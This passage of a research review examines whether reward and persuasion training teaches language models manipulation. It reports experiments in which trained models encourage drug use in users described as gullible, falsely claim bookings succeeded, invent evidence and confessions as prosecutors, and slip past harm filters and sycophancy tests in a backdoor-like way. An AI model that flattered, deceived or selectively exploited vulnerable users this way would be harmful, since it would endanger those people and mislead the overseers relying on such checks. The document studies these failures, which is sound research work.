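| Booking | 2.91 | 8.28 | Claimed success, hid the error or talked the user out of booking |
| Advice | 8.35 | 9.50 | Left out the risks |
| Politics | 6.76 | 9.62 | Agreed with even extreme views |

Before training, the model rarely did anything harmful, though it gave some bad advice and readily agreed with users about politics. Harmful replies became common within a few rounds and then grew more extreme. When a chef who had once overdosed asked about taking heroin before a critic's visit, the trained model called it a great idea. It told a transplant patient that skipping one dose of an anti-rejection drug probably wouldn't make much difference. The model also told a couple that their anniversary table was booked after the restaurant's reservation system had failed. Three of Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest with 27 billion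 parameters, also became much more harmful after the same kind of training.

The ratings are weak evidence of what real people approve of, because Williams and colleagues wrote the simulated users' preferences into the instructions. For example, they told the model playing an exploitable overspender that the user "would like the chatbot to affirm their decision to overspend". But the experiment shows how quickly a model can stop following its safety training when the reward conflicts with it.

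The settings also test different kinds of influence. Exploitable therapy users already want encouragement, so giving it to them is sycophancy, even when it is dangerous. The booking lie is deception because the chatbot earns its rating by making the user believe something false. The advice setting comes closest to manipulation because the chatbot gains by changing what an undecided person does.

### One exploitable user in fifty

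Many people who ask for help with an addiction would rather hear a hard truth than an excuse. Williams and colleagues therefore added ordinary users to the therapy setting, and these users gave high ratings when the chatbot discouraged the harmful behavior. Notes about the users described ordinary ones as independent and exploitable ones as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were exploitable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behavior in them and to behave appropriately with the rest.

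The ratings show why the model had to be selective. The model trained only on exploitable users averaged 8.61 with them but 1.42 with ordinary users, who had given the starting model 6.79. If 2% of users are exploitable, the average rating under each policy would be:

- Encourage everyone: 0.02 × 8.61 + 0.98 × 1.42 ≈ 1.56
- Behave like the starting model with everyone: 0.02 × 4.30 + 0.98 × 6.79 ≈ 6.74
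- Encourage only exploitable users: 0.02 × 8.61 + 0.98 × 6.79 ≈ 6.83

Selective encouragement gets the highest average satisfaction, but by less than a tenth of a point, so a company that tracked only the average would hardly notice the difference. Training can still produce this policy because the gain is concentrated in a few conversations, each of which scores more than four points higher.

The model trained with 2% exploitable users got about half of that gain. Its average rating from them rose from 4.30 to 6.50, while the full gain would have taken it to 8.61. Its rating from ordinary users also rose, from 6.79 to 7.14, so most customers of such a chatbot would have found it slightly improved.

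To illustrate the difference, Williams and colleagues gave this model two prompts that differed only in the character traits in the notes. In both, a restaurant owner named Mateo has yelled at his sous chef and snapped at his wife, and wants to learn to control his anger. When the notes described him as receptive to feedback and willing to explore the causes of his anger, the model praised his courage in facing the harm he was doing and asked what might lie behind his need for control. When they described him as open to the chatbot's suggestions and convinced that its advice is infallible, the model told him that his staff and family were weak and that he should yell at them more often.

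A shorter test used a model trained with a user group in which 10% were exploitable. When a user asked whether to try methamphetamine, the model strongly advised against it. After Williams and colleagues added two lines saying that the user depended on the chatbot and tended to treat its words as absolute truth, the model recommended the drug.

These pairs show that changing only the described traits can reverse the advice. Williams and colleagues chose a few examples to illustrate the effect, so the pairs don't measure how often it happens. During training, the two groups of users had entirely different stories.

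### How the model told users apart

Describing someone as gullible might give the model too strong a hint. The exploitable users weren't really gullible in how they rated replies, since they approved only of encouragement to do what they already wanted. But a model might still connect the word with people who are easy to mislead. Williams and colleagues therefore tried four other ways to distinguish the groups, this time making half of the users exploitable:

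- Favorite color: the notes associated exploitable users with red and ordinary users with blue, through details such as a lucky red armband or a blue stress ball. The model learned to encourage the users who liked red, and it learned this faster than it had with the gullible users.
- Clear differences in the message: there were no notes, but exploitable users sounded more eager for permission. The model again learned faster than in the original test.
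- Subtle differences in the message: a reader would find it hard to tell the groups apart. The model also struggled when it saw only one message, but did better after the user had replied once.
- Identical opening messages: only the user's later reply could reveal the group. The model behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with exploitable users and in 20% of those with ordinary users.

The results therefore don't depend on the word "gullible". Williams and colleagues suggest the word may even have slowed training, because a safety-trained model might take extra care with someone described that way.

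The tests leave open whether a model could find a small minority from weak clues. Suppose a model thinks there is a probability q that a user is exploitable. Using the ratings above, encouragement earns more than the starting model's behavior when

8.61q + 1.42(1 − q) > 4.30q + 6.79(1 − q)

This is true when q is above about 0.55. If half of all users are exploitable, a slight clue is enough to pass that threshold. If only 2% are, the clue must be about 60 times as common among exploitable users as among ordinary ones. This is a rough guide, since a model can also give mild encouragement and see how the user responds. Notes that describe someone as dependent on the chatbot were a strong enough clue in the 2% experiment, but a single phrase in a real message rarely would be. Williams and colleagues tested the weaker clues only when half the users were exploitable.

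A real chatbot could gather stronger evidence over many conversations, especially if it has memory. In *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk about the experiment, Carroll (2024) warned that a model can use any information it has about particular users or raters to exploit their individual weaknesses.

### Filters, tests and written reasoning

Williams and colleagues tried to prevent the harm by using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking setting it led to subtler steering. In one case, a user wants a film festival pass but worries that reading subtitles will be tiring, and the ticket system returns an error. After ordinary training, the model made up a price and dates for the pass. After training with the filter, it agreed that subtitles can be tiring and suggested trying a shorter film before buying anything. The filter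 model's input included the error, and its instructions described hiding errors as deception, but it often missed this tactic. Carroll compared the problem to whack-a-mole, because removing one tactic leaves the reward for others in place.

The filter failed differently in therapy and politics, where it caught most of the harmful conversations but the model became harmful anyway. The model had learned from borderline replies that the filter classified as harmless, and went further in the direction that users seemed to like. Mixing in standard safety data didn't help much either, even when it made up as much as 75% of the total.

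Standard tests often missed the change. One of Sharma and colleagues' sycophancy tests measures how much a model's accuracy shifts when a user hints at an answer. The average shift was 0.14 for the starting model and 0.13 after therapy training with 2% exploitable users. A therapy model trained with extra safety data scored 0.06, so it looked better than the starting model, but it still encouraged harmful behavior. A model that misbehaves only with certain people will usually pass a test that doesn't include anyone like them. Williams and colleagues compare this to a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model behave badly, and suggest that users could create one by accident through their ratings.

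Asking a model to explain itself wasn't a reliable check. Williams and colleagues had a trained therapy model write out its reasoning before replying, which they hadn't trained it to do. In that reasoning, the model nearly always presented the harmful advice as good for the user. In an extreme test, the notes described a panel of thousands of doctors who were certain that the user would die if he took methamphetamine. The model dismissed the doctors' judgment and recommended the drug in most of its 20 replies, and it advised against the drug in only one.

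Williams and colleagues call this motivated reasoning, after the human habit of finding arguments for what one already wants to do. But their instructions pressed the model to keep asking why it had each goal, which may have made its explanations more dramatic. A written explanation also doesn't necessarily reflect what produced the reply.

### Familiar tactics

Most of the tactics look like amplified versions of things the starting model could already do. It already gave some harmful advice and often agreed with users about politics. It could probably lie about bookings too, because a model trained only in the advice setting did so consistently, with an average rating of 7.68 on bookings, compared with 2.91 for the starting model. The advice-trained model had received no feedback on bookings, so it can't have discovered the lie by trial and error there, and training on advice had instead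 made it more likely to use a tactic it already knew.

The extreme encouragement in the therapy setting is harder to grade. Each training round usually sampled 160 conversations per setting, and new behavior could arise only through random sampling. A reply with a 1 in 1,000 chance would appear in only about 15% of rounds. Since harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds, training probably began with replies that were already common, such as sympathetic ones that left out a warning, and moved toward extreme ones in small steps. The filter experiment supports this, because the model reached extreme replies after learning from mild ones.

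The starting model may therefore be one that would practically never produce the final replies. If so, they count as composition, though their parts are familiar: praise for the person's talent, permission to do it just this once, and a promise that they can stop tomorrow. Sampling the starting model many times on the same prompts would settle the grade.

The subtler booking tactic is the best candidate for composition. It uses the user's own doubts to hide a failure, much as a shop assistant might tell a customer that a sold-out coat wouldn't have suited them. But the user had already mentioned the subtitles, and the starting model may sometimes have discussed them without mentioning the error. If so, training only made a chance omission more frequent.

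### Is the choice of victim new?

The selective behavior is retargeting, because the model learned a rule about which users to give ordinary flattery and permission. The favorite-color test is the clearest evidence. Before training, there was no reason for a person's liking for red to affect advice about gambling, but afterwards it determined whether the model encouraged them.

Swindlers have long followed such rules. A dishonest financial adviser may serve most clients well for years and steal only from a widower who never reads his statements. The satisfied clients make the widower's complaint harder to believe. A rule to exploit people who trust the chatbot too much is the same idea, and the human text that models learn from contains many stories about it.

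The rule about red differs in that the model almost certainly learned it from the ratings, since human text is very unlikely to recommend encouraging the bad habits of people who like red. But a swindler would learn it too if people wearing red kept falling for the same trick. Looking for signs of an easy victim is an old method, even when a particular sign is new. This sign was useless outside the experiment, because Williams and colleagues had invented the connection between red and vulnerability.

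Training on real users might reveal a sign of vulnerability that nobody knew about. A swindler notices obvious things about victims, such as loneliness or age, but training on millions of conversations might connect susceptibility with punctuation, the time of day or the order in which someone tells a story. That would be a discovery about people, even if the model used it only to decide whom to flatter. Simulated users can't lead to such a discovery, because researchers choose the differences between the groups. The model had trouble with subtle differences, much as a person would.

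### What the simulation leaves out

Williams and colleagues simulated their users because collecting ratings from real people for each new version of the model would have been expensive, and letting a chatbot encourage addicts to relapse could have harmed them. They argue that the simulated ratings need to be realistic only for a small minority of users, since the model learned to target such a minority. Some people probably would reward a chatbot for excusing their worst habits, but it is much less certain that they would reveal this tendency clearly enough for a model to identify them.

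Some of the conditions rewarded harmful behavior more than real use would. A real booking tool works most of the time, and a customer who arrives at a restaurant and finds no reservation can still complain. People who take bad advice are sometimes unhappy with the results. Williams and colleagues acknowledge both points and say they wanted to show that such behavior can emerge, not to estimate how common it would be.

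The chatbot also gave only one or two rated replies per conversation, which left no time for tactics that depend on slowly building trust or cutting someone off from friends. In exploratory runs of up to ten turns, training was too unstable to make the models much more harmful than the short conversations had. A better training method might find more effective tactics, including some that random sampling would miss. The experiment provides little evidence against new forms of influence because it gave them little chance to appear.

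### Records of real users

Williams and colleagues point out that, as of late 2024, the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm had occurred on some of the few platforms known to train on user feedback. They mention a man who died by suicide and another who wanted to kill Queen Elizabeth II. But these platforms were companion apps, which may attract lonely people and invite intense conversations however their models are trained. The GPT-4o update also doesn't settle whether training on feedback leads models to single out vulnerable users, since its flattery was not limited to them.

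*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who had reported psychological harm from using chatbots. Many belonged to a support group, and some had appeared in news stories. The researchers developed 28 labels for what users and chatbots did, and had a Gemini 3 model apply them. On a sample of 560 messages, the model's labels matched the researchers' labels nearly as well as the researchers' labels matched one another's.

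More than 80% of the chatbots' messages contained signs of sycophancy, and in 21.2% the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient. About 15.5% of the users' messages showed delusional thinking. When users revealed violent thoughts, the chatbot encouraged them in a third of cases. One person expressed love for the chatbot and believed that OpenAI was committing genocide and that its employees had to die. This person died by suicide while exchanging messages with the chatbot.

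In these logs, real chatbots reinforced the beliefs of vulnerable people over thousands of messages, but this doesn't show that the chatbots singled those people out. Moore and colleagues selected people who had reported harm and left out logs with no sign of delusion. Without similar logs from people who weren't harmed, nobody can tell whether the chatbots were less sycophantic with them.

Longer conversations contained many more declarations of romantic interest and claims of sentience. Conversations also tended to continue much longer after a message that expressed romantic interest or friendship. Moore and colleagues say that these topics could be either a cause or a result of excessive use, so the pattern doesn't establish that the chatbots had learned to use affection to keep people talking. People who are already attached to a chatbot may talk to it for longer and also invite it to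 declare its love. A chatbot's safeguards may also weaken as a conversation gets longer.

Even if affection did keep people talking, that wouldn't show that feedback training had taught the chatbots to use it, since a base model can already write love letters and stories about conscious machines. To find out what training added, a developer could take the users' messages from such logs, along with messages from people who were not vulnerable, and give them to versions of the chatbot saved before and after feedback training. If the later version was more affectionate or more willing to confirm strange beliefs with everyone, training had strengthened an existing behavior. If it changed only with the vulnerable users, it had learned to target them.

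## What happens when persuasion itself is rewarded

The experiments described so far rewarded models for approval, which they could win by influencing people. Other experiments have rewarded models directly for changing someone's mind. This differs from feedback training because nobody has to like the answer, but it most strongly rewards whatever tactics persuade people. If reinforcement learning produces new influence tactics, these experiments are a good place to look for them.

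### Persuading by choosing what to reveal

Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, used reinforcement learning to make a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, better at changing the opinions of a simulated listener. They based the task on Bayesian persuasion, an economic theory in which the persuader decides what information the listener gets but can't falsify it, and the listener knows this.

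A persuader can have a large effect without lying. Suppose a judge thinks there is a 30% chance that a defendant is guilty, and convicts if the chance reaches 50%. The prosecutor orders a test that comes back positive for every guilty defendant and for three in seven innocent ones. A positive result raises the chance of guilt to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7), or 50%. The judge therefore convicts 60% of defendants, although only 30% are guilty and the judge knows how the test works.

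A language model can break the theory's main rule, because nothing stops it from making up evidence.

### A prosecutor and a simulated juror

Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, studied what a model does when it is rewarded for persuasion. They used 1,221 criminal cases from 1674 to 1913 from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, each with a fixed list of evidence. The model played the prosecutor and had three messages to persuade a juror, played by a larger language model. After each message, the juror gave its reasons and its estimate of the probability of guilt. The prosecutor's reward was the total rise in that estimate, plus a small bonus for using the right format.

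The fixed list makes lies easier to detect because any witness or document that isn't in the case file is invented. In an ordinary debate, a checker has to find out whether each claim is true.

The neutral version of the juror began with a 50% estimate of guilt, while the stubborn version began at 10% and had instructions to demand overwhelming evidence. Before training, the model Qwen3-8B raised the stubborn juror's estimate by 37 percentage points on average. After 100 steps of reinforcement learning, it raised the estimate by 86 points, close to the maximum of 90. For the smaller Qwen3-4B, the average increase went from 49 points before training to 86 after.

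Much of the new evidence was false. Training against the stubborn juror raised the number of invented claims from about one per game to more than six, and nearly every game contained at least one. Training against the neutral juror had a weaker effect, with inventions in 73% of games. The inventions also spread to two tasks outside the training, selling a house and giving nutrition advice. This happened even though the prosecutor's instructions included "Be honest about what you present."

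In one case, two men were accused of stealing a sailor's bag of clothes. After the prosecutor's first message, the stubborn juror put the probability of guilt at 45%, explaining that nobody had seen the theft and neither man had confessed. The trained Qwen3-4B, acting as prosecutor, then made up a confession in one defendant's handwriting and a surveillance video from a public house that showed the two men at 8:17 p.m. The collection of trials ends in 1913, before surveillance video existed.

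A real juror would not have taken the video seriously. The simulated juror was told that the prosecutor might withhold evidence but that whatever he revealed "is always true". These instructions fit the theory of Bayesian persuasion, but they gave the juror no grounds to doubt what the prosecutor revealed, and there was no defense lawyer to object. The experiment therefore shows how far a model will go with a listener who trusts its facts completely, but not how well the same inventions would work on people.

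### Why honest and dishonest strategies both paid

To see how the prosecutor's methods changed, Wei and colleagues had a language model check each game for 42 persuasion strategies. They classed 31 as acceptable, including logical argument, storytelling and compliments, and 11 as misaligned. Some of the misaligned strategies distort the facts, through invention or misrepresentation, and others coerce the listener, through threats or misstating the burden of proof. The average number of misaligned strategies per game rose by more than 25%. That count excludes time pressure and priming (the use of subtle cues that people often don't notice), because both were classed as acceptable. Both can be manipulative by the definition used earlier.

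The researchers then looked for the strategies associated with high rewards. They collected 8,800 games from the two models under various instructions, some of which told the model to use only one strategy. For each strategy, they measured the correlation between its presence and the juror's final estimate of guilt. They first subtracted the average differences between cases, models and instructions, because otherwise a strategy could look effective just because it appeared more often in easy cases.

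Misrepresentation, invention and telling the juror what to believe were among the methods most strongly correlated with higher estimates of guilt. Logical argument and anchoring (giving the listener an early reference point) also correlated with higher estimates. The reward depended only on the juror's final estimate, not on how the model raised it. A juror who follows a sound argument raises the estimate, and so does one who believes an invented confession, because anyone who believes a confession ought to think guilt more likely, whether or not it is genuine.

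However, a model can run out of honest evidence, because each case file contains a limited number of items and some of them help the defendant. It can always invent another document. This may be why training increased invention so much, and why the increase was largest against the juror who was hardest to convince.

The correlations fit the condition that Shapira and colleagues worked out for sycophancy, which is that training spreads any behavior that tends to come with above-average reward. But the correlations don't prove that each strategy worked by itself, because strategies appear together. For example, a message with an invented confession will probably also declare that the case is closed.

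In a forgery case, the trained Qwen3-8B told the juror what to believe by writing that the probability of guilt was "now 98% or higher". Lawyers urge juries to convict, but they rarely name a percentage. The model's instructions described a juror who started at 10% and updated by the rules of probability, and the juror had to answer with a number. Suggesting that number may work on a language model that has to produce one but have little effect on a person. This is the least familiar tactic in the experiment, and it may exploit the simulation.

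Training amplified the models' habit of inventing evidence, since both already made up about one claim per game beforehand. People have also long used false confessions and forged letters in trials. More skillfully, the prosecutor invented the specific evidence the juror had said was missing. Fraudsters do this too when they hear a victim's doubts and produce a certificate to settle them. Nobody measured how often the models tailored their inventions this way before training, so it isn't clear whether training taught them the tactic or only reinforced it.

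### Lying or failing to notice

A model that invents evidence might treat the claim as unsupported and present it anyway, or it might fail to register that the claim is missing from the case file. To separate these possibilities, Wei and colleagues took invented claims from different points in training and asked the models whether each was a true fact about the case. In one version of the test, the model saw only the case and its evidence. In the other, the judge interrupted the trial just before the point where the model had made the claim and required a truthful answer.

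The results pointed in both directions:

- Inventions from later in training were easier to recognize, so the models were making more blatant claims.
- Given the same set of inventions, later versions of a model accepted more of them as true.
- Models accepted more inventions when they were playing the prosecutor than when they judged the claims outside the trial.

Wei and colleagues conclude that some of the inventions were deliberate and others were honest failures to check. But the answers given during the trial are weak evidence of honest failure, because a prosecutor willing to lie to the juror might also lie to the judge, and the lie would look like a mistake. Questions asked outside the trial avoid most of this problem, and the models' answers to those also showed them getting worse at recognizing inventions as training went on.

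By Emmons's definition, the invented evidence counts as deception whether or not the models recognized it as invented, because training favored it for the false beliefs it caused. The distinction matters more for the remedy. If the models had invented evidence only because they couldn't recognize it as invented, teaching them to recognize it should have helped. Wei and colleagues added this to the training, and the models became almost perfect at spotting invented evidence but used just as many misaligned strategies as before.

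Rules and good examples didn't work well either. Listing forbidden strategies in the instructions reduced their use by 6% in one model and 14% in the other before training, but the models soon went back to them once the reward depended on persuasion alone. The models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that a strategy was forbidden just before using it. Training them first on honest examples delayed the change but didn't prevent it.

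Changing the reward worked better. Subtracting 0.3 points for each misaligned strategy cut the number of such strategies by more than half, but the models also gained much less persuasive power. The best compromise combined the penalty with the written rules and honest examples from a stronger model. Coercion fell more than distortion. The same language model assigned the penalty and counted the strategies afterwards, so part of the improvement could come from wording that it fails to detect.

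### Asking questions before making the case

A model that has three messages to persuade a trusting juror gains little by finding out what the juror cares about. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) used longer conversations and more complicated listeners. Each simulated person had a hidden reason to resist: a firm belief, a threat to their identity, a dislike of pressure, or mixed feelings. In one scenario, a hospital's chief medical officer has to persuade a senior doctor to give up a treatment protocol he helped develop. The senior doctor is hiding two complications that the protocol caused, and fears that a change would reopen the review.

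The training method, PROBE-RPO, gives a reward after every message. Outside the conversation, the researchers asked the simulated person three questions: whether the persuader understood their worries, whether it was persuasive, and whether they felt more open to the proposal than before. For each question, they took the model's probability of answering yes and subtracted its probability of answering no. If B is the average of the three results, the reward for a message was

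(B after the message − B before it) / 2

The persuader also gained 3 points for full acceptance and 1 for conditional acceptance, and lost 1 for no decision and 3 for a refusal. Another language model scored the persuader's strategy, adding or subtracting up to 2 points.

In 120 test scenarios, the trained model, which started from Qwen3-4B, won full acceptance 52.5% of the time, compared with 5.0% for the starting model and 25.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5, the best of the untrained competitors. The starting model was rarely refused, but its conversations usually ended without a decision.

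About 80% of the trained model's first messages contained an open question about the person's concerns. The model then asked these questions less often and moved on to detailed plans and requests for a commitment. Liu and colleagues report that this pattern emerged from reinforcement learning without explicit instructions about the phases of a conversation.

But every persuader received instructions, under the heading "Diagnose first", to ask about the person's concerns before arguing. The language model that scored strategy also gave credit for asking open questions before arguing, and one of the three questions put to the simulated person was about being understood. Before training, the model already asked more questions early in a conversation than later, and Claude Haiku 4.5 followed a similar order when given the same instructions. Training therefore strengthened a pattern that the researchers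 had described to the model and rewarded.

The pattern isn't new to people either. Sales courses teach staff to find out what customers need before describing a product, and doctors ask about symptoms before they recommend a treatment. Good negotiators have long used a subtler move, letting the other side feel that the idea was theirs, and the model did much the same in one test conversation. It had to persuade the head of a laboratory, whose hidden profile made him resist any pressure, to repeat an experiment before publishing it. The model offered a 30-day plan with no forms or committees, then let him make the decision and set the terms, and he agreed.

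Liu and colleagues labeled all 5,108 of the persuaders' messages by the moves they contained. Open questions brought the largest rise in the reward based on the simulated person's beliefs, but had no clear effect on whether the person accepted. Spelling out who would do what and when was associated with a 16.4-point higher chance of acceptance, but had the worst effect on the belief reward. When the researchers doubled the weight of the belief reward, the model moved people's stated beliefs about as far but won full acceptance in only 25.0% of scenarios at the same stage of training. A company that rewarded its chatbot for making customers feel understood could get one that is very good at asking about their worries but does little to resolve them.

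Liu and colleagues used language models to simulate people and didn't test the persuader on humans. They could test whether the reward alone leads a model to ask questions first by removing the instruction and the strategy score and training it again. If the questions returned, that would still be amplification, because the starting model can already ask them.

### Choosing the most persuasive draft

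Experiments with real people are more informative about what persuades them, though they involve weaker forms of training. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest, in which 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a statement before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared them with a control group.

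Researchers used 56,283 earlier conversations to train a reward model that predicted how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, a language model wrote at least 12 drafts and the reward model chose the one to send. The researchers didn't use the reward model for reinforcement learning. With two open Llama models, choosing among drafts this way increased the average change in opinion by 2.32 percentage points. The smaller one, with 8 billion parameters, went from about 6 points to about 9, which made it at least as persuasive as an August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The gain for commercial models averaged only 0.63 points, perhaps because their drafts were too similar to leave much choice.

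This method was unlikely to uncover a new tactic, because the language model never changed and every reply was one it would write anyway. A kind of reply that it writes once in 1,000 attempts has about a 1% chance of appearing among 12 drafts. The result does show that even choosing among 12 ordinary drafts makes a measurable difference to real people.

The researchers found that information best explained how persuasive the models were. Of the eight strategies they tried, telling the model to provide facts and evidence worked best. It changed opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. Appeals to the listener's moral values and deep canvassing, a method that relies on listening and sharing experiences, both did worse than the plain instruction. Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points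 more persuasion. Tailoring the messages to the individual added less than half a point.

However, the added information can't easily explain the reward model's whole effect. Using it to choose among drafts added 1.15 claims per conversation to the Llama models' output. At 0.3 points per claim, that would account for about 0.35 of the 2.32 points gained. This estimate is rough, because the relationship between claims and points across strategies may not hold within a single strategy. Still, it suggests that the reward model was also selecting for something else, which could be as ordinary as clearer writing or more relevant facts.

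The gains in persuasion came with lower accuracy. Choosing drafts with the reward model lowered the Llama models' share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to provide information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. That version was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower, although the two were probably similar in size. The difference came from OpenAI's later training, but outsiders can't tell which part of that training caused it.

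The false claims seem to have been a by-product. When the researchers told the largest Llama model to use made-up information, it made more false claims but wasn't more persuasive. But in the Old Bailey games, made-up claims were associated with higher rewards. This may be because a model arguing about housing or taxes can always find another true claim, so a false one adds little, while a prosecutor with a thin case file has nothing else to add.

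A smaller experiment casts doubt on how much preference training contributes. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) had 835 Americans read texts on ten political questions. Training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to imitate persuasive arguments made it more persuasive by 0.30 standard deviations, a small to moderate effect. Further training on pairs of stronger and weaker arguments added only 0.03. The British study found nearly the opposite, with a clear gain from the reward model but not from imitating successful conversations.

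The two experiments differ in too many ways to say which is more typical. Dalmiere and colleagues used single texts instead of conversations, and first trained their model on conspiracy websites so that it would stop refusing. In their test, GPT-4 was no more persuasive than a neutral text. Their preference training used existing arguments, so the model never learned from trying its own. Neither experiment let a model discover a tactic by trial and error with people.

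### Why expert debaters lost

A contest with skilled people might also reveal a secret technique. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, for the competition mentioned earlier. The debaters helped choose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. They changed opinions by 8.3 points on average, and the AI models changed them by 4.6 points more. None of the 275 people who argued about politics in the first two studies had an estimated effect as high as the AI average.

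The researchers then tried to close the gap by coaching the debaters and by restricting the AI. They let 43 of the debaters study the AI for about eight hours. These debaters could talk to it, read its instructions, and see what it would have written at any point in their own past conversations. Measured within each study, the AI's lead fell from 6.0 points to 4.1, but the debaters' own improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. The AI normally sent about 294 words in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write messages of about the same length at about the same speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

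This suggests that the AI was winning by saying more. A trick of wording or psychology should still work in a 50-word message, and debaters who had seen it used should have been able to copy some of it, but they couldn't match the AI's speed. The limits cut the AI's checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Listeners' ratings fit this explanation. They rated the slower AI much lower on the strength of its arguments and on how much they had learned, while their ratings of how well they felt understood fell only about half as much.

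The number of claims doesn't fully explain persuasiveness, though. Coaching raised the debaters' count by 1.6 claims, or 54%, which means they made fewer than five per conversation. The slowed AI made about 12 and only tied with them. The debaters were therefore more persuasive per claim, so any extra skill in that match seems to have been theirs.

False claims worked about as well as true ones. Listeners were about as likely to think a persuader had lied or made things up regardless of what share of its claims were false. The example of the trusting juror at the Old Bailey is therefore more realistic than the surveillance video makes it seem, at least for claims that sound plausible.

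The contest doesn't show what training for persuasion could add, because the models had only general training from their developers. Their instructions were to persuade by providing information, so it isn't surprising that they won that way. Slowing the AI reduced the number of facts it could give, but it also removed anything else that needs space, such as a long argument built up in stages. A model trained on thousands of real conversations might do something different. The data for this exists, but the UK AI Security Institute doesn't share most of the transcripts, partly because people could use them to train such a model.

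A model rewarded for persuasion would learn whatever its reward measured, and people's opinions right after a conversation are a poor guide to their lasting ones. When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. Rewarding the immediate change would favor methods that work in the short term.

### The techniques models and people use

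If models had found their own ways to persuade, their everyday writing might contain methods that people don't use. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) compared models' writing with people's. They took 40 questions from Reddit forums for marketing, politics, mental health and simple explanations, and had five models discuss them with simulated users. A language model then looked for 40 known persuasion techniques in 7,657 of the models' messages and in 372 popular comments by people on the same questions.

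The models used 35 of the techniques and the people used 27, with 26 in common. Only the people made threats. Nine techniques appeared only in the models' messages, but this isn't evidence of invention, because a fixed list of known techniques can't reveal a new one. The models also wrote 20 times as many messages as the people did. A technique that people use in one comment out of 500 would have almost an even chance of being absent from a sample of 372.

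The clearer difference was in how often models and people used each technique. Logical argument appeared in 68.9% of the models' messages and 22.6% of the comments. Models also used far more framing, which means stressing the good or bad side of something. People relied more on fear, guilt and anger, and on their own experience, which a model doesn't have. When Poungpeth and colleagues told the models to be persuasive, logical argument and framing became even more common, while the share of messages that helped users think through their own reasons fell from about a fifth to 3.7%.

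All five models had finished their training, so the comparison doesn't show where the mix came from. Claude Sonnet 4 used more logic and evidence than average, while Qwen3 used more encouragement and appeals to positive emotions, which made its mix the closest to that of the Reddit comments. Their developers' choices must account for some of these differences.

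## Influence learned with few or no human examples

The models that flattered and persuaded people in these experiments were all trained on a vast amount of human writing, so any tactic they used might have come from there. A few other experiments avoid this problem because their learners had not been trained on any text. Most of them predate today's chatbots and took place in simple games or simulations, but they can still show whether trial and error alone is enough to find a way of influencing people.

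### A hand that only seemed to grasp

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained simulated robots on human judgments, with a method that developers later adapted for chatbots. The robot starts by moving at random. A person repeatedly compares two short clips of its behavior and picks the better one. These choices train a reward model, as raters' rankings later did for InstructGPT. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 such judgments, which took less than an hour of one person's time.

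In another task, a robot was supposed to grasp an object. It learned instead to hold its hand in front of the object, where the camera's view made it look like a successful grasp. This was deception by Emmons's definition. OpenAI solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the evaluators judge depth.

Nobody had shown the robot this trick, and it had no text to copy it from. But a hand that moves at random will sometimes pass in front of the object, and training may have made that accidental position more common because evaluators approved of it. The trick also isn't new, since tourists use it when they pose for photographs that seem to show them holding up the Leaning Tower of Pisa.

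### An adversary trained on a model of people

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, tested learned influence on people more systematically. They wanted to train an artificial adversary to steer people's choices, but this would have taken far more trials than people could provide. They therefore used a stand-in:

1. They took records of people playing a simple game with no adversary, and trained a small neural network to predict each player's next choice.
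2. They used reinforcement learning to train the adversary against this simulated player, rewarding it when the player did what they wanted.
3. They let the trained adversary play against new people.

The records showed how people react to wins and losses, but contained no examples of anyone trying to steer them.

In the first game, people chose between two squares 100 times and earned a cent whenever a smiley face appeared. Before each choice, the adversary decided whether each square would pay. It tried to make people prefer one square, the target, but had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each, so neither was better overall. The 157 people who played against it chose the target 70% of the time, compared with an expected 50% without influence. The simulated player chose it 76.4% of the time.

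Dezfouli and colleagues worked out the adversary's tactics by watching it play the simulated player. It began by repeatedly rewarding the target square. Once the player had settled on that square, the adversary assigned rewards to the other square when the player was unlikely to choose it, so they went unseen. It conserved the target's rewards by giving them only some of the time, then gave them more often for a while if the player switched squares. One simulated player tended to try the other square once and return to the target if it got no reward. The adversary put a reward on the other square just after each of these visits.

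In the second game, people had to press a key when they saw a common symbol and hold back when they saw a rare one, which appeared in 10% of the 350 trials. The adversary controlled only the order of the symbols and had no access to players' responses. People made 11.7 mistakes on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random. The adversary placed more of the rare symbols late in the game, when people were more prone to error, but spread them out enough that players didn't become alert.

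In the third game, which was about trust, a person received 20 units of money in each of ten rounds and could invest any part of it with the adversary. The investment tripled, and the adversary chose whether to return none, a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the tripled amount. When Dezfouli and colleagues trained the adversary to maximize its own earnings, it repaid generously at first, then sharply reduced its repayments and returned nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more than a partner that repaid random amounts. A second adversary, trained to equalize the two players' earnings, narrowed the gap between those earnings.

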